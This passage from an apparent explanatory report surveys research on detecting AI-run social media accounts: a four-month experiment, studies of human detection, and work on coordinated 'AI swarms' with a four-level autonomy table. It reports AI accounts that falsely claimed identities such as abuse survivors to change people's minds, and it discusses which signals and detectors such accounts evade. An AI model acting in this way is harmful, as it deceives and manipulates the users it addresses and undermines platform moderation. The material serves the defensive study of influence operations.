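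The experiment lasted four months, but individual accounts may have been active for less time. They posted an average of about 46 comments each, or one every two or three days if they ran throughout. Most of the detectors described earlier would treat a posting rate that low as normal. According to public reports, users credited each account with changing between 6 and 12 people's minds.

The text provided more evidence for detection. The median comment was 226 words long, enough for a modern text detector. In about 43% of the comments, the account claimed a personal identity, such as a trauma counsellor or a survivor of abuse. Jaidka and Ahmed also found that the accounts cited authority more often and disagreed more sharply than human commenters on the forum.

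A moderator could have looked for contradictions in an account's claims over several months, but it is unknown whether this would have exposed the accounts. The case also doesn't show that a detector would have missed them, since it wasn't a test of detection.

### How well people recognise AI accounts

In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice an AI in a live group chat. The 786 participants worked on short tasks in groups of three without being told that some of their teammates might be AI. Afterwards, they labelled 32% of the AI teammates and 28% of the human ones as AI, a difference that could be due to chance.

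Participants tended to suspect teammates who replied quickly or sounded scripted, but neither was a reliable sign. A classifier that used features of the conversation, such as how varied the vocabulary was, had an AUC of 98%. But it was trained on chats with the same AI agents, so it might do worse at detecting others.

Participants in *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) also could not reliably distinguish machine-written news articles from human-written ones. The study collected 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people.

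By contrast, in *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026), middle-school pupils playing a live game were much better at finding the AI players than three language models given the same transcripts. The pupils knew there were impostors, which may have helped. The models included GPT-4o-mini and an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama, which are far weaker than the models Desai and colleagues tested.

These experiments show that a user who meets an AI account once will probably not recognise it, so user reports may be a weak defence. None of the experiments gave people months of an account's history to read. A reviewer who reads the whole history might do better, but researchers have not yet measured this for accounts written by current models.

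### Groups of AI accounts that run themselves

The accounts described so far followed plans that people had made. Researchers also worry about "AI swarms", groups of AI agents that remember past interactions, coordinate with one another and adjust a campaign largely by themselves. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) finds no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale, though the components are advancing quickly.

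They define a swarm by five properties, each of which can be present to a greater or lesser degree. It has several agents, coordinates them towards a shared aim, keeps their identities or roles over time, adapts to feedback, and can divide up tasks without constant human direction. They also describe four levels of AI involvement:

| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1. AI-assisted content | People use models to write, translate or vary messages |
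| 2. Coordinated personas | Many accounts keep distinct identities, but people largely direct them |
| 3. Adaptive campaign | Agents change their messages or targets according to the response, with less supervision |
| 4. Goal-revising swarm | Agents also change the campaign's intermediate aims and reassign tasks |

The fox8 botnet seems to fit the second level. Yang and Menczer suspect that one fixed set of probabilities determined what its accounts did and how often. Schroeder and colleagues regard the fourth level as speculative. They expect people and AI to run campaigns together before fully autonomous swarms appear. Models would produce content in volume and translate it, while people would contribute judgment, local knowledge and established accounts.

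*An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) examined Chirper.ai, a site similar to X where every user is an AI agent with a memory. The agents influenced one another's behaviour and tended to connect with similar agents, as people do. This shows that accounts run by such agents can sustain a social network, but not that they can pass as people on an ordinary platform or keep a deceptive campaign going.

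An agent that keeps a record of its claims should contradict itself less often, which could weaken one of the remaining signals. Factual and cultural mistakes may still reveal some accounts. Schroeder and colleagues note that models perform worse in many African languages, which can lead to such mistakes. But moderation tools also perform worse in these languages, so they may miss the mistakes or wrongly flag genuine speakers.

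The lack of evidence for swarms is only mildly reassuring. Investigators found both fox8 and the Navalny campaign because the accounts had posted error messages, so the known cases probably overrepresent careless operators. Investigators also can't reliably tell from posts alone whether a person or a program decided to change a campaign's message. An AI company may be able to tell from its records when its customers run such a campaign, but not when an operator runs an open model on private computers.
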